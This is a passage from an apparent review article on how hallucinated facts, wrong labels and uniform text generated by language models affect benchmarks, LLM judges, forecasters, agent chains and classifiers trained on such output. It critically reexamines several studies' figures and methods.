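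Other mistakes are subtler. Gemma 4 31B called a man a neurologist because his field was neurology. Most readers would let that pass, and it may be true, but a program that builds a list of doctors would add him even though he might be a researcher.

### Data that contradict what the model knows

A model may also "correct" accurate data that look implausible, such as a share price that has halved overnight. Kochelka and colleagues tested for this by swapping some of the names, dates and numbers in their facts for others of the same type, which made the facts false. A third version used entities that do not exist.

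On matched sets, false facts lowered the average faithfulness score by only 0.049 points and fictional facts by only 0.030. With false facts, the large models' scores fell from 4.94 to 4.92 and the small models' from 3.80 to 3.73.

A false statement can only conflict with what a model has learned if the model has learned the true version, and these were fairly obscure local facts. When Kochelka and colleagues asked the models to label each set as true, false or fictional, the best model was right 54% of the time and the small models did little better than guessing. But the large models were just as faithful to sets they had labelled false as to sets they had labelled true, and the medium models were slightly more faithful to the sets they had labelled false. So the low average effect is not only due to gaps in what the models had learned.

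Averages can still hide a few serious failures, such as Llama 4 Scout's "correction" of the date of the Battle of White Mountain. The same model also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because Kryl had not been born yet. The reasoning was sensible, but rejecting the date was wrong because the prompt told the model to use only the supplied facts. A system that needs exact values should probably have the model flag a suspicious value separately and leave it unchanged in the text.

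Stronger wording in the prompt did not help. Kochelka and colleagues added a paragraph telling the models to treat every fact as authoritative, even if it seemed false, and never to correct it. The average score fell by 0.012. Llama 4 Scout's score fell by 0.188, although the researchers attribute the largest changes to formatting in Upper Sorbian.

### Peaks, dips and averages

Many automated posts describe a series of numbers over time, such as prices or daily sales. *CaTS-Bench* (Zhou, Yashwante and colleagues, 2025) tested models on this task with 1,746 series on subjects such as crime, farming, retail sales and COVID-19. Each model received the numbers, a plot and some background, and wrote a short caption. Removing the plot made little difference to most models.

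Another language model then extracted any claims about the average, maximum and minimum, and a program compared them with the true values. A claim counted as correct if it was within 5% of the true value, and leaving a claim out did not lower a model's score.

| Model | Averages correct | Maxima correct | Minima correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 92.6% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.6% | 98.4% | 97.3% |
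| Gemma 3 12B | 76.7% | 96.7% | 94.9% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 55.4% | 89.0% | 78.1% |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 48.8% | 79.2% | 61.4% |
| QwenVL 32B, writing a program | 98.5% | 99.2% | 99.3% |

The smaller models were off by more than 5% on about half of their averages. This fits the idea that arithmetic on tokens is hard for them, since an average has to be calculated, while a maximum can be copied from the list.

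In the last row, the model wrote a short Python program that produced the caption, so ordinary code did the arithmetic. Comparing this result with plain QwenVL, which got 49.6% of averages right, exaggerates the benefit of writing programs, because Zhou and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model for the plain version and a 32-billion-parameter model for the programs. Still, the program-writing model beat GPT-5.1 on averages, which is impressive for a model that runs on a good home computer.

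The scores for maxima and minima are too high because they ignore dates. LLaVA 1.6 described an index of farm inputs in El Salvador as dipping slightly in 2016 and peaking at 102.48 in 2018. The dip came in 2014 and the peak in 2017, and the caption omitted the decline after the peak. Its figure for the peak is correct, so the check would count it as a success. A trading program that used the caption would treat the index as still at its high.

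When the researchers removed the numbers and left the plot, LLaVA made up values. It started the index at 90.5 and moved the peak to 2014. A model that has to read figures off a chart image is therefore a poor choice for this kind of work when the figures are available.

Models also struggled to match values with dates in a multiple-choice test. With six values supplied as text, eight models picked the right one for a given date 33% to 57% of the time. With long series, most models scored close to chance. Zhou and colleagues removed questions that another model answered correctly, so these scores understate how well models would do on ordinary questions.

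Fine-tuning on captions written by Gemini 2.0 Flash improved most models, but it also led them to make more claims. Before fine-tuning, 14% of captions by Idefics 2, a model with 8 billion parameters, mentioned an average or something similar, and 46% of its averages were correct. Afterwards the figures were 95.5% and 86%. Because the model gave averages so much more often, the share of captions with a wrong average rose from roughly 8% to 13%, even though each average was more likely to be correct. These are rough estimates, made by multiplying the share of captions that mentioned an average by the share of averages that were wrong.

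A caption about farm productivity in Malawi shows how such an error can change the message. Productivity averaged 98.93 over the decade, well above the long-run average of 61.88. A fine-tuned LLaVA gave the long-run average as 94.84 and called the recent average "moderately higher", which made an exceptional decade look only slightly good. The standard prompt includes the long-run average, so the model probably misread it.

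### How far to trust the judges

Most of these error counts come from LLM judges, and a different judge can change the result. Kochelka and colleagues first used DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, which put the penalty for false facts at 0.177 points, compared with 0.049 from Kimi K3 for the same texts. DeepSeek also counted roughly three times as many hallucinations.

Kimi is the better judge on the available evidence. It matched a human annotator's score on 71% of 108 texts that were not used to tune the judge's prompt, compared with 48% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek had seemed reasonably accurate on the texts used for tuning, where 81% of its scores were within one point of the human score. Relying on that result alone could have led to a convincing but inflated finding about models resisting implausible data.

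Kimi has a bias too. It scored texts about true facts 0.35 points higher than the human annotators did, but texts about false facts only 0.16 points higher. This 0.19-point gap is almost four times the penalty that Kimi was supposed to measure, so the real penalty could easily be zero.

Song and colleagues had both of their judges, GPT-5.1 and Gemini, mark errors in every Qwen3 text. The correlation between the judges' error counts was 0.955 across whole systems, but only 0.67 across individual texts. For uncheckable claims in individual texts, it was 0.26. In one set of 48 weather forecasts, GPT-5.1 marked 20 claims as uncheckable and seven as misleading, while Gemini marked one as uncheckable and 57 as misleading.

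Human annotation is not completely reliable either. Three researchers involved in the study annotated 240 texts and agreed well on which systems were better. They agreed less on how many errors a single text contained, scoring 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For misleading statements, their agreement was about zero.

LLM judges are therefore good enough to choose between two models for a job. Using one to filter out bad posts is much riskier, because each decision depends on its verdict about a single text, and fabrications are among the errors on which judges agree least.

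### Where the two trading posts fit

Byrd's two faulty posts are a useful test of these error classes. None of the three benchmarks covers the posts, so the labels below are judgment calls.

| Scheme | "10,000 shares being unloaded" | Selling short while expecting a bounce |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Incorrect fact against the full order record, perhaps not checkable from ten orders | Misleading or other |
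| Kochelka and colleagues | Unsupported information | No good match |
| Zhou and colleagues' number check | Missed, because it does not cover totals | Missed |

The label for the invented sale depends on whether the judge sees the full order record or only the ten orders from the prompt. Either way, these benchmarks try to count this kind of error.

The bull trap post is harder to classify because its fault is in the reasoning. The closest classes are "misleading", on which human annotators agreed no better than chance, and "other", which also includes clumsy writing. A model could score well on all three benchmarks and still write posts like this one.

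## Experiments on systems that decide from text

Benchmarks count errors, but a false sentence does harm only when something acts on it. Byrd's sentiment agent used only the posts. Other systems also give the reader the underlying numbers, which could expose a false summary if the reader relies on them over the summary.

### When the text contradicts the numbers

*When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven open-weight models small enough to run on a home computer: Qwen3 with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

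Each case uses a made-up risk score between 0 and 1, with one reading a minute. The model predicts whether the next reading will be above or below 0.5. It gets a list of past readings, a short summary in words, or both. To create a conflict, the researchers pair the readings with a summary of a different series that points to the opposite answer.

The task is easy by design, because the next reading is always at least 0.35 away from the threshold and the score usually moves by less than 0.1 per minute. The models did very well when given only the correct source, so most of their mistakes when sources conflicted came from following the wrong source.

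A program, not a language model, wrote the summaries by filling in templates with phrases such as "rose gradually", so the experiment tests only the system that reads them. The summaries never state a reading, so they can't contain an invented figure like Byrd's 10,000 shares.

There were four kinds of conflict, with 2,000 cases for each setting:

| Conflict | What the prompt reveals about the sources | Result |
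|---|---|---|
| Text against numbers | Nothing that favors either | Qwen3 favored the numbers, Llama and Mistral leaned towards the text, and Gemma was the most balanced |
| Old against new | Timestamps; the newer source is always right | Most models followed the newer source fairly reliably |
| Reliable against unreliable | Half of the readings are missing, or a note warns that the summary used corrupted data | Most models did worse than with timestamps |
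| Observations against a tool's forecast | An outside tool analyzed the same observations; its forecast is always wrong | The worst results, with Qwen3 and Gemma often near 0% when the observations came first |

In the first kind, the model has no way to tell which source is right, so its accuracy measures a preference rather than skill. A model that always follows the numbers scores 100% when they are right and 0% when they are wrong. Some of the larger Qwen3 models fell below 50% when the text was right. Favoring the numbers would be useful in a system with good data and unreliable summaries, but harmful in one with a broken sensor and a correct maintenance report.

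In one example of the third kind, four of eight readings are missing and the others are 0.36, 0.19, 0.15 and 0.16, but the summary describes a high risk. The benchmark counts the summary as correct. A careful person might well trust the four readings instead, so some of the drop in accuracy may reflect reasonable behavior.

Many models accepted forecasts that were close to impossible. In one example, a summary describes a risk that started high, rose and stayed high, and the tool then predicts 0.27 for the next reading, a steeper fall than these series would plausibly show. Llama and Mistral were much better at resisting such forecasts. A model could similarly give a generated post that predicts a fall in price more weight than the order data next to it.

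The order of the information mattered in all four settings. Models generally gave more weight to whatever came last, and accuracy in the forecast setting improved a lot when the observations followed the forecast. Putting the source data after the generated text is therefore an easy precaution. Timestamps may also need care, because a post normally carries a later time than the orders it describes, and a model that favors recent evidence might treat the old data in the post as new. Carletti and colleagues did not test that case.

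These preferences also depended on the order and meaning of the answer options A and B. Changing either shifted Qwen3 4B's accuracy in the first kind of conflict by 20 percentage points on average, Mistral's by 17 or 18, and Qwen3 14B's by 5 or 6. When the models read only a correct summary, the same changes shifted accuracy by at most about 2 points. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and had to answer without reasoning first, so newer ones that reason may handle conflicts better.

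### Forecasters that read descriptions

A forecasting program can also take text alongside a series of numbers. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Does Multimodality Lead to Better Time Series Forecasting?*, compared such programs with purely numerical ones on 14 datasets covering subjects from farming to medicine. The numerical programs had the lowest mean squared error (the average of the squared differences between forecast and outcome) on six of the 14. Text was more likely to help when the numerical program was weak or there was plenty of training data.

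To find out what kind of text helps, the researchers made artificial time series in which a pattern changes. In one version, the change comes just as the forecast period begins, and only the text mentions it. In the other, the change is already visible in the past values. The table shows the mean squared error.

| What changes | Only the text reveals it: without text | With text | Past values show it: without text | With text |
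|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 0.811 | 0.477 | 0.449 | 0.428 |
| Seasonal pattern | 0.299 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Spike | 3.851 | 3.267 | 5.798 | 5.714 |

Text that repeated what the numbers showed made almost no difference. On real data, Zhang and colleagues also had a language model describe the past values and gave that description to the forecaster. This led to higher error than any other kind of text they made. The comparison favored the other kinds, which they wrote with knowledge of the future, but the result is consistent with the idea that rewriting data cannot add evidence.

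Su, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Text Reinforcement for Multimodal Time Series Forecasting*, used a local model, Qwen3-1.7B, to write new text for a forecaster. They gave the model a time series, some basic statistics and any reports that came with the data. The averages below cover eight subjects.

| Text given to the forecaster | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.771 |
| The original reports | 0.768 |
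| Text from Qwen3-1.7B, without extra training | 0.953 |
| Text from Qwen3-1.7B, after training | 0.631 |

Text from the untrained model raised the average error by 24%. Nearly all of the increase came from one subject, climate, where the error rose from 1.657 to 2.972. Across the other seven subjects, the average error rose only from 0.645 to 0.666, and in three of them the error fell. The paper does not establish what went wrong with the climate texts.

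Training then brought the forecast error 18% below the level without text. Su and colleagues rewarded Qwen for texts that led to better forecasts and for using words such as "peak" and "seasonality". Neither reward depended on whether the text was true. If false mentions of a peak improved the forecast, the model would have learned to write more of them. The researchers also retrained the forecaster on the new texts after each round, which may account for part of the gain. This shows that a small model can learn to write text that improves one particular forecaster's predictions, but a person or another program reading the same text has no reason to trust it.

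Misleading text is a bigger problem than redundant text. In *TSFM Meets LLM* (2026), Ram, Narasimhan and colleagues gave a language model past values and accompanying text, mostly news and reports, and used it to forecast future values. The numerical forecasting model Chronos-2 then took that forecast as an extra input, along with a measure of confidence based on how closely several of the language model's forecasts agreed.

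Combining Qwen3-4B with Chronos-2 beat Chronos-2 alone in 81 of 95 comparisons. The average absolute error fell about 3%, from 0.745 to 0.719. Ram and colleagues then sorted the cases by how much the text had improved the language model's own forecast. When the text had made that forecast worse, the combined system usually did worse than Chronos-2 alone, and high confidence made its performance even worse.

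Agreement between samples can be unreliable as a safety check, since one misleading report can influence all of them. Sorting the cases also required knowing the outcomes, so it could not be used to screen out bad text in live use. Ram and colleagues leave a check on the text's reliability to future work.

### False descriptions that raised scores

However, Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Hallucinations Help?* that mostly unfaithful descriptions of molecules could improve language models' predictions of the molecules' properties.

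In one experiment, seven models were given a molecule in SMILES notation, which writes a chemical structure as a line of characters, and asked a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether it can stop HIV from replicating. Some prompts also included a description of the molecule that a language model had written from the same notation. An automatic detector rated these descriptions as only 7% to 21% consistent with reference texts. Those percentages are rough because another language model, MolT5, had written the references, but the descriptions were clearly unreliable.

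The scores are ROC-AUC values, which give the percent chance that a model assigns a higher "yes" score to a randomly chosen positive molecule than to a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 50 and perfect ranking gives 100. Llama 3.1 8B had the most striking gain, from 41.7 to 57.5, when it read descriptions written by Llama 3 8B.

The next table shows scores averaged over five datasets. The third column gives the best result with text from Llama 3 8B, ChemLLM or GPT-4o, the three text generators in the paper's main comparison. The last column gives the result with factual text built from PubChem, a public chemistry database.

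| Model answering the question | No description | Best model-written description | Factual description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 61.2 | 57.1 | 60.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.7 | 57.5 | 64.1 |
| Ministral 8B | 56.6 | 59.4 | 62.3 |
| Falcon3-Mamba 7B | 44.1 | 53.7 | 45.5 |
| ChemLLM 7B | 46.3 | 51.3 | 54.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.0 | 54.6 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4o | 49.9 | 55.3 | 56.1 |

Four of the seven models scored below 50 without a description, which is worse than guessing. Anyone with labelled examples could improve such a model by reversing its answers. Reversal would give Llama 3.1 8B a score of 58.3, slightly more than it scored with the descriptions, and would also beat the descriptions for Falcon3-Mamba and ChemLLM. So the descriptions mostly moved these three models from worse than guessing to slightly better. Llama 3 8B, which had the best score without a description, got worse with every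 model-written one.

Factual text from PubChem did better than the best model-written text for six of the seven models. It added an average of 7.8 points across all seven, compared with 4.1 for GPT-4o's descriptions. The advantage may not come only from the text being true, because PubChem's text includes the compound's names, which could help a model use information about known drugs from its training data. PubChem also covers only 88% of the molecules.

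Some of the scores are also very noisy. ClinTox, a dataset about drugs that failed trials because they were toxic, had a test set of 148 molecules with only 11 positives. A score on so few positives has a standard error of about 9 points. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 35.3 to 68.1 on ClinTox, which accounted for about 41% of the model's total gain. But noise doesn't explain the whole gain, because the same model rose from 38.1 to 56.8 on the HIV data, with 4,113 molecules.

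Yuan and colleagues tested Llama models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Compared with no description, providing one raised their average scores by 11.6, 2.0, 12.4 and 5.4 points, respectively. A low starting score predicts these gains better than model size does, although Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more from a description. The two models that gained the most had the lowest starting scores, 40.7 and 41.7.

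They also collected the descriptions that made Falcon3-Mamba more confident in the right answer than any of the three baselines did, and found that 85% of these misdescribed the molecule's structure. That percentage doesn't mean much without the same figure for the descriptions that did harm, which may get the structure wrong just as often.

A simpler explanation for many of these cases is that extra text nudged Falcon3-Mamba towards "no", whatever the text was about. In the dataset on whether molecules can enter the brain, the right answer is "no" for 16% of molecules, and descriptions from five of the seven writers helped in 16% to 18% of cases. In the HIV data, the right answer is "no" for 96%, and descriptions from six writers helped in 78% to 92%. This is roughly the pattern such a nudge would produce. The nudge can't explain the scores in the table, because ROC-AUC depends only on how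 a model ranks the molecules, but it undermines the idea that particular errors were useful.

A better test would have included a corrected version of each description, and perhaps a description of some other molecule. A text that gets the structure wrong can still mention a relevant chemical group, so the true parts might explain the result. The study does show that less faithful text doesn't necessarily lower a downstream score, but it gives no good reason to leave the errors in.

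### An error passed from model to model

Each model added to a chain is another chance to detect an error. But the chain also rewrites the error several times, which can make it harder to recognize.

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) tracked altered figures through a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. The first agent extracted figures from company filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third turned them into prose, and the fourth checked it for consistency. Each agent after the first received only the previous agent's text. All four ran on GPT-4o mini, a hosted model.

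Right after the first agent finished, a program altered two or three of its figures, for a total of 346 across 140 questions. It changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. In Singh and Pawar's example, Boeing's cost of goods sold changes from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The second agent calculates a rise of 8.3% from the false figure, the third attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions, and the fourth approves the report. Restoring the original figure at that point would not be enough, because the report would still contain the miscalculated increase and an explanation for it.

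Two detectors checked the text at every stage. GPT-4o searched for suspicious claims without access to the filings, and a simple program compared the numbers with reference figures.

| Text from | Altered figures that GPT-4o flagged | Altered figures that the program flagged |
|---|---|---|
| First agent (extraction) | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Second agent (calculation) | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Third agent (prose) | 53.2% | 65.0% |
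| Fourth agent (review) | 50.9% | 67.1% |

Most of the decline came before the review. In the final reports, neither detector flagged 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%). Singh and Pawar count all 82 as surviving errors, but some may no longer have been in the text. In a later run with no checks, 39% of the altered figures were missing from the final report. But a report can omit the $71.2 billion figure and still contain the 8.3% rise.

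The share that GPT-4o flagged is also hard to interpret because the paper does not report how many correct figures it flagged. Four other models did the same job on the first agent's text, and the share of altered figures they caught ranged from 51% for Llama 3 70B to 87% for Qwen3.5-397B, which is far too big to run at home. They caught 71% to 98% of the altered percentages but only 49% to 86% of the altered dollar amounts, probably because a wrong amount for a large company often still looks reasonable. An invented sale of 10,000 Apple shares would also look reasonable.

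In the later run, with agents based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Singh and Pawar ran the number-checking program at different points in the process. With no checks, 60.7% of the altered figures were still in the final report. One check at the end left 58.4%, and checks after each of the first three agents left 16.2%. They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one.

But the earlier checks passed corrections to the next agent, while the final check could only detect errors and so could hardly have removed any. A fairer comparison would have let the final check correct the report or send it back. The experiment does support the more modest conclusion that a program with access to the right figures can stop most altered numbers if the next agent receives the corrections.

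The paper's claim that 89.3% of errors escape a check on the finished prose is also misleading. That check flagged 10.7% of all 346 figures, but earlier checks had already removed most of them, leaving only 24.6% in the text. The last check therefore caught roughly 43% of the figures that remained. Prose does seem to make errors harder to find, but by much less than the paper suggests.

Errors can also shrink along a chain of agents. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last, while factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769. The score combines similarity to reference facts with an LLM judge's opinion, so 0.272 doesn't mean that 27% of claims were false. Perhaps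 the later agents removed doubtful claims along with some correct ones.

The two studies gave the later agents different information. Jamshidi and colleagues gave every agent the original question and all the earlier answers, on topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. A model can correct a mistake about photosynthesis using what it learned in training, but its training doesn't cover who sold Apple shares this morning. A system that passes on only the generated text, as Byrd's did, is closer to the chain that Singh and Pawar tested, although their chain ended in a report rather than a trade.

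### Changing only the invented detail

None of these experiments changes only an invented detail and then records the system's decision. Singh and Pawar come closest because they altered individual figures, but they measured whether the figures stayed in the report. Carletti and colleagues replaced the whole summary. Yuan and colleagues, like the forecasting studies, compared different texts, or results with and without text, so the true statements changed along with the false ones.

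Byrd's study lacked the same comparison, between posts as written and posts with only the unsupported claims corrected. It would not be difficult to run, as long as the corrections kept each post's tone and length. If the corrections changed 2% of decisions, 800 pairs of posts would be enough to estimate that share to within about one percentage point.

A third version of each post should change the wording but none of the facts. Some models are so sensitive to presentation that any edit might alter their decisions, as the 20-point shift in Qwen3 4B suggests. If harmless rewording also changed 2% of decisions, the invented details would not be the cause. The test should also record the size of each changed decision, because one large mistaken trade can lose more money than a hundred small ones.

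## Experiments on classifiers and models trained on generated text

A model trained on generated posts or labels makes its decisions without referring back to them. When a decision is wrong, researchers have no accompanying generated text to check for errors, so they usually compare models trained on different data.

### Wrong facts, wrong labels and uniform text

Suppose a developer has a local model write training examples for a classifier that labels posts about a share as positive or negative. One post might report a pension fund sale that never happened but be correctly labeled "negative" because it sounds negative. Another might sound cheerful but be labeled "negative". Or the posts might all be accurate and correctly labeled, but describe the same few situations in nearly the same words.

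A sentiment classifier should react to these faults differently from a model that has to state facts, such as a chatbot:

| Fault in the training examples | Sentiment classifier | Model that states facts |
|---|---|---|
| False fact, right label | Little harm, since the tone still fits the label | Harmful, since the model may learn the falsehood |
| Wrong label | Harmful, especially if the errors lean one way | Usually no separate label, so a wrong answer is itself the false fact |
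| Correct but uniform text | Harmful for unusual wording and rare classes | Harmful for rare facts, which drop out |

The first row assumes that the label describes the text, unlike in the earlier example where it recorded a later price move.

Wrong labels do the most damage when they lean one way. Suppose there are two classes, and a post of a certain kind has a probability q of belonging to the rarer one. If the labeler flips a share e of all labels at random, the share of such posts that get the rare label is

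e + (1 − 2e)q

For any error rate e below 50%, this share exceeds one half exactly when q does. With enough examples, an ideal classifier would therefore make the same choices as with perfect labels. If the labeler instead misses a fraction m of the rare class and never mislabels the other class, the share is (1 − m)q. When m is 40%, the classifier picks the rare class only if q exceeds 83%. When m is 50% or more, the classifier never picks it, however much data it trains on.

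### Labels from a local model

Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, tested labels that the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 gave to real texts. Both models are small enough to run locally. They trained RoBERTa, the type of classifier that read Byrd's posts, five times on each set of labels.

Each cell below gives accuracy followed by macro-F1. An F1 score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

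| Task | Human labels | Labels from Qwen2.5 3B | Labels from Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (positive or negative) | 93.8 / 93.8 | 93.3 / 93.3 | 93.0 / 92.9 |
| Product categories | 96.3 / 96.2 | 66.1 / 66.6 | 92.7 / 92.9 |
| Stance in political manifestos | 83.6 / 79.4 | 66.0 / 41.9 | 71.5 / 60.6 |
| Hateful and offensive tweets | 91.1 / 75.2 | 86.9 / 65.2 | 83.9 / 56.5 |

For plain sentiment, Qwen's labels were almost as good as human ones. On the manifestos and tweets, where some classes are much rarer than others, macro-F1 fell far more than accuracy. With labels from the 7B model, accuracy on the tweets dropped by 7 points and macro-F1 by 19. Lu and Smith checked the errors by hand and found that both Qwen and the RoBERTa models trained on its labels did consistently worse on minority classes, as one would expect if the labeler often misses them.

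The larger Qwen seems to have been the worse labeler for tweets, but accuracy varied by about 5 points between runs, so the difference may be noise. Runs also differed on the manifestos, where all five models trained on human labels agreed on 82% of the test texts, compared with 30% for the five trained on 7B labels. A company that retrained such a classifier on the same data could see many of its decisions change.

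Performance also leveled off earlier with Qwen's labels. Lu and Smith explain this by splitting the expected error into two parts:

total error ≈ gap between Qwen's labels and the true ones + error from having a limited sample

More examples shrink only the second part. The explanation is sound, but the experiment lacks a control that uses human labels with the same number of errors added at random. That control would have shown how much of the damage came from errors biased in one direction.

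Other results are more favorable. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a 2026 survey, describes classifiers that matched human-label baselines after training on labels that several language models had agreed on. Requiring agreement can remove errors that only one model makes, but not errors that all the models share.

### Rare cases that disappear

Text can lose rare cases even if every sentence is plausible. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained models on real medical text, used them to generate more, trained fresh copies of the original models on that output alone, and repeated the process.

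By the fourth generation, the vocabulary of generated radiology reports had shrunk from 12,078 words to about 200, and a sample contained no mention of a mass, nodule or fracture. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-8B on eye clinic notes, terms for the types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent.

He and colleagues also trained a system that writes reports from chest X-rays. The share of reports that gave the all-clear despite a serious finding rose from 13% to 40%. The rate of invented findings stayed at about 20%, so a check for hallucinations alone would not have detected the decline.

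In one collection of clinical notes, the real text contained 656 different medical terms, the first generated version 464 and the fourth 222. The 29% drop in the first round is more relevant to someone who generates a dataset once. Few developers would train four generations without any real data, and mixing some in slowed the decline.

The harm from training on uniform text may not show up in a small trial. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) compared models trained on generated and human-labeled examples in several languages and found similar results up to about 100 examples. After that, the models trained on human-labeled data kept improving while those trained on generated data stagnated. At 400 examples the gap reached 5% in widely used languages and 10% in less common ones. The paper suggests that human-labeled samples are more diverse.

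### An advisor trained on false answers

For a model that has to state facts, the content of the examples matters more. In *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, Hosen (2025) trained Mistral 7B to advise students who want to study abroad. Mistral 7B can run locally, but the training text came from Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early Google model that runs in the cloud. Gemini wrote all 2,676 conversations, and Hosen used 2,274 of them for training.

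A program created the questions by filling templates with random countries, universities and degrees. Some asked about courses that do not exist, such as a master's in data science at Harvard Medical School, and Gemini invented entry requirements for them. Hosen's quality checks covered format, duplicates and length, but not factual accuracy. Every conversation passed the format check.

Hosen later sampled 40 training answers and had an LLM judge look for errors, checking disputed claims against outside sources. Eleven answers (27.5%, 95% interval 16% to 43%) contained a clear factual error. Including less certain errors raised the count to 16 (40%, interval 26% to 55%). These figures are rough because no person checked the judge's verdicts on individual answers.

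The trained model was worse than the original. On 50 new questions, a judge that did not know which model wrote each answer preferred the original on 23 and the trained model on 9, with 18 ties. Hosen then checked some of the answers against official sources and found four confident errors by the trained model on questions where the original made none.

One of the four false claims was that international students in Australia qualify for Medicare, the public health scheme, after six months. They generally do not, and their visas require them to hold private cover. A training answer had made the same claim but gave the period as 12 months. The trained model had apparently learned the false premise but generated a different number.

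After training, the model's answers scored higher on an automatic measure of similarity to reference answers, because Gemini had written both the training text and the reference answers. A developer who looked only at that score would have concluded that the training worked.

Hosen checked only 18 questions, all of which the judge had scored differently for the two models. The original model had done better on 16 of them, so the four-to-nothing result is not an error rate. It is also unclear how much of the decline came from the false training answers. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) found that Llama 3 models answered factual questions best after training on only 240 examples, and often got significantly worse with more. Hosen proposes a good test of this, checking whether the trained model also gets worse on topics where its training answers were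 right.

Gemini had no source to work from, which probably made its answers worse. In *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo wrote training text from supplied books, and spot checks found no factual errors. The teacher model in Song and colleagues' distillation experiment also worked from supplied records, and its student made fewer errors than before.

### How many wrong answers a model can tolerate

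Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, varied the share of wrong answers deliberately. They trained GPT-4o, a much larger model than Mistral 7B, on 6,000 examples at a time and had an LLM judge rate its answers to 100 new questions. These are the results for finance, where the wrong training answers were obviously wrong:

| Wrong training answers | Rated dangerous or harmful | Rated excellent |
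|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72 | 2 |
| 75% | 51 | 6 |
| 50% | 10 | 17 |
| 25% | 0 | 14 |
| 10% | 0 | 16 |
| GPT-4o without this training | 0 | 89 |

According to the paper's abstract, performance degrades "dramatically" when 10% to 25% of the data is incorrect. The table does not support this for dangerous answers. Excellent answers did become much rarer, even with 10% incorrect data, but Ouyang and colleagues did not train a model on correct answers only, so the drop could come from the style of the training answers, including the correct ones.

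Wrong answers may matter even less when a model is learning a skill. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a Stanford dissertation, describes training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 difficult problems with worked solutions from Gemini. About half of the final answers were wrong, yet the model's score on a standard mathematics test rose from 84.0% to 92.6%. Yang suggests that the model learned how to lay out its reasoning, using knowledge it already had. A model that gives visa advice gets no such benefit from learning a false rule.

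### Factual errors in pretraining text

Yang also measured errors in text generated for pretraining. The method first trains a model on a fixed set of web documents, then teaches it to write a document related to a given one. The model generates a large amount of new text from the original set, and a new model trains on the real and generated text together. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) first reported the results for the 3-billion-parameter model.

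Automated fact-checking of 10,000 documents from each source gave the error rates below. The last column compares the new model's average accuracy on six sets of questions with that of a model trained for just as long on only the real documents, repeated 20 times.

| Model | Real text available | Generated documents with a factual error | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 10 billion tokens | 15.1% | 2.3 points |
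| 3 billion parameters | 50 billion tokens | 8.7% | 0.8 points |
| 6 billion parameters | 50 billion tokens | 6.5% | 1.3 points |

The rate for real documents was 1.8%. The fall from 15.1% to 8.7% came with five times as much real text, but total training also grew fivefold, so the measurement does not separate their effects.

The check counted only verifiable errors, so it probably missed many invented details. In one example, a real post complains that the staff at a San Diego café do not know how to make excellent espresso. The article generated from it calls the baristas "amazing" and adds that almost half of the city's coffee shops are on one avenue. By the standards of data-to-text generation, the first error is a misreading and the second an apparent fabrication, although the model had not been asked to stay faithful to the post.

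The generated text still helped, even on tests of factual recall. In the smallest run, which had the highest error rate, scores on two sets of trivia-style questions rose by 3.4 and 3.7 points. Generated text made up 37.5% of the training in that run, so documents with a known type of error made up only about 7% of the total, assuming similar lengths. The other model was also a weak comparison because it was trained repeatedly on the same documents. Fresh real text would have helped more, with an average gain of 5.5 points. Yang did not report a run with the faulty documents removed, so the errors may have reduced the gains.

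### Invented headlines that helped a sentiment model

A case study in *Synthetic Data in Investment Management* (2025), published by CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, found a larger benefit. It compared two versions of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small local model, trained to classify the sentiment of financial headlines and tweets. One was trained on 822 real examples, and the other on the same examples plus 200 sentences that GPT-4o had written and labeled. On 117 real test sentences, the F1 score, weighted by class size, was 75.3% for the first version and 85.2% for the second.

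One of the invented sentences is "Home Depot's CEO steps down abruptly amidst internal controversies", labelled "negative". The label is correct whether or not the event happened, so a classifier can still learn from it. The same sentence in Hosen's training data could have taught the advisor a false fact. This difference is the main reason the two results are compatible. GPT-4o was also a stronger model than Gemini 1.0 Pro, and real examples made up four fifths of the classifier's training set, whereas Hosen used none.

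*When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026) reports similar evidence from another field. Classifiers could learn from generated text that did not read like a patent, as long as it reflected the right category, but a search system needed more realistic text.

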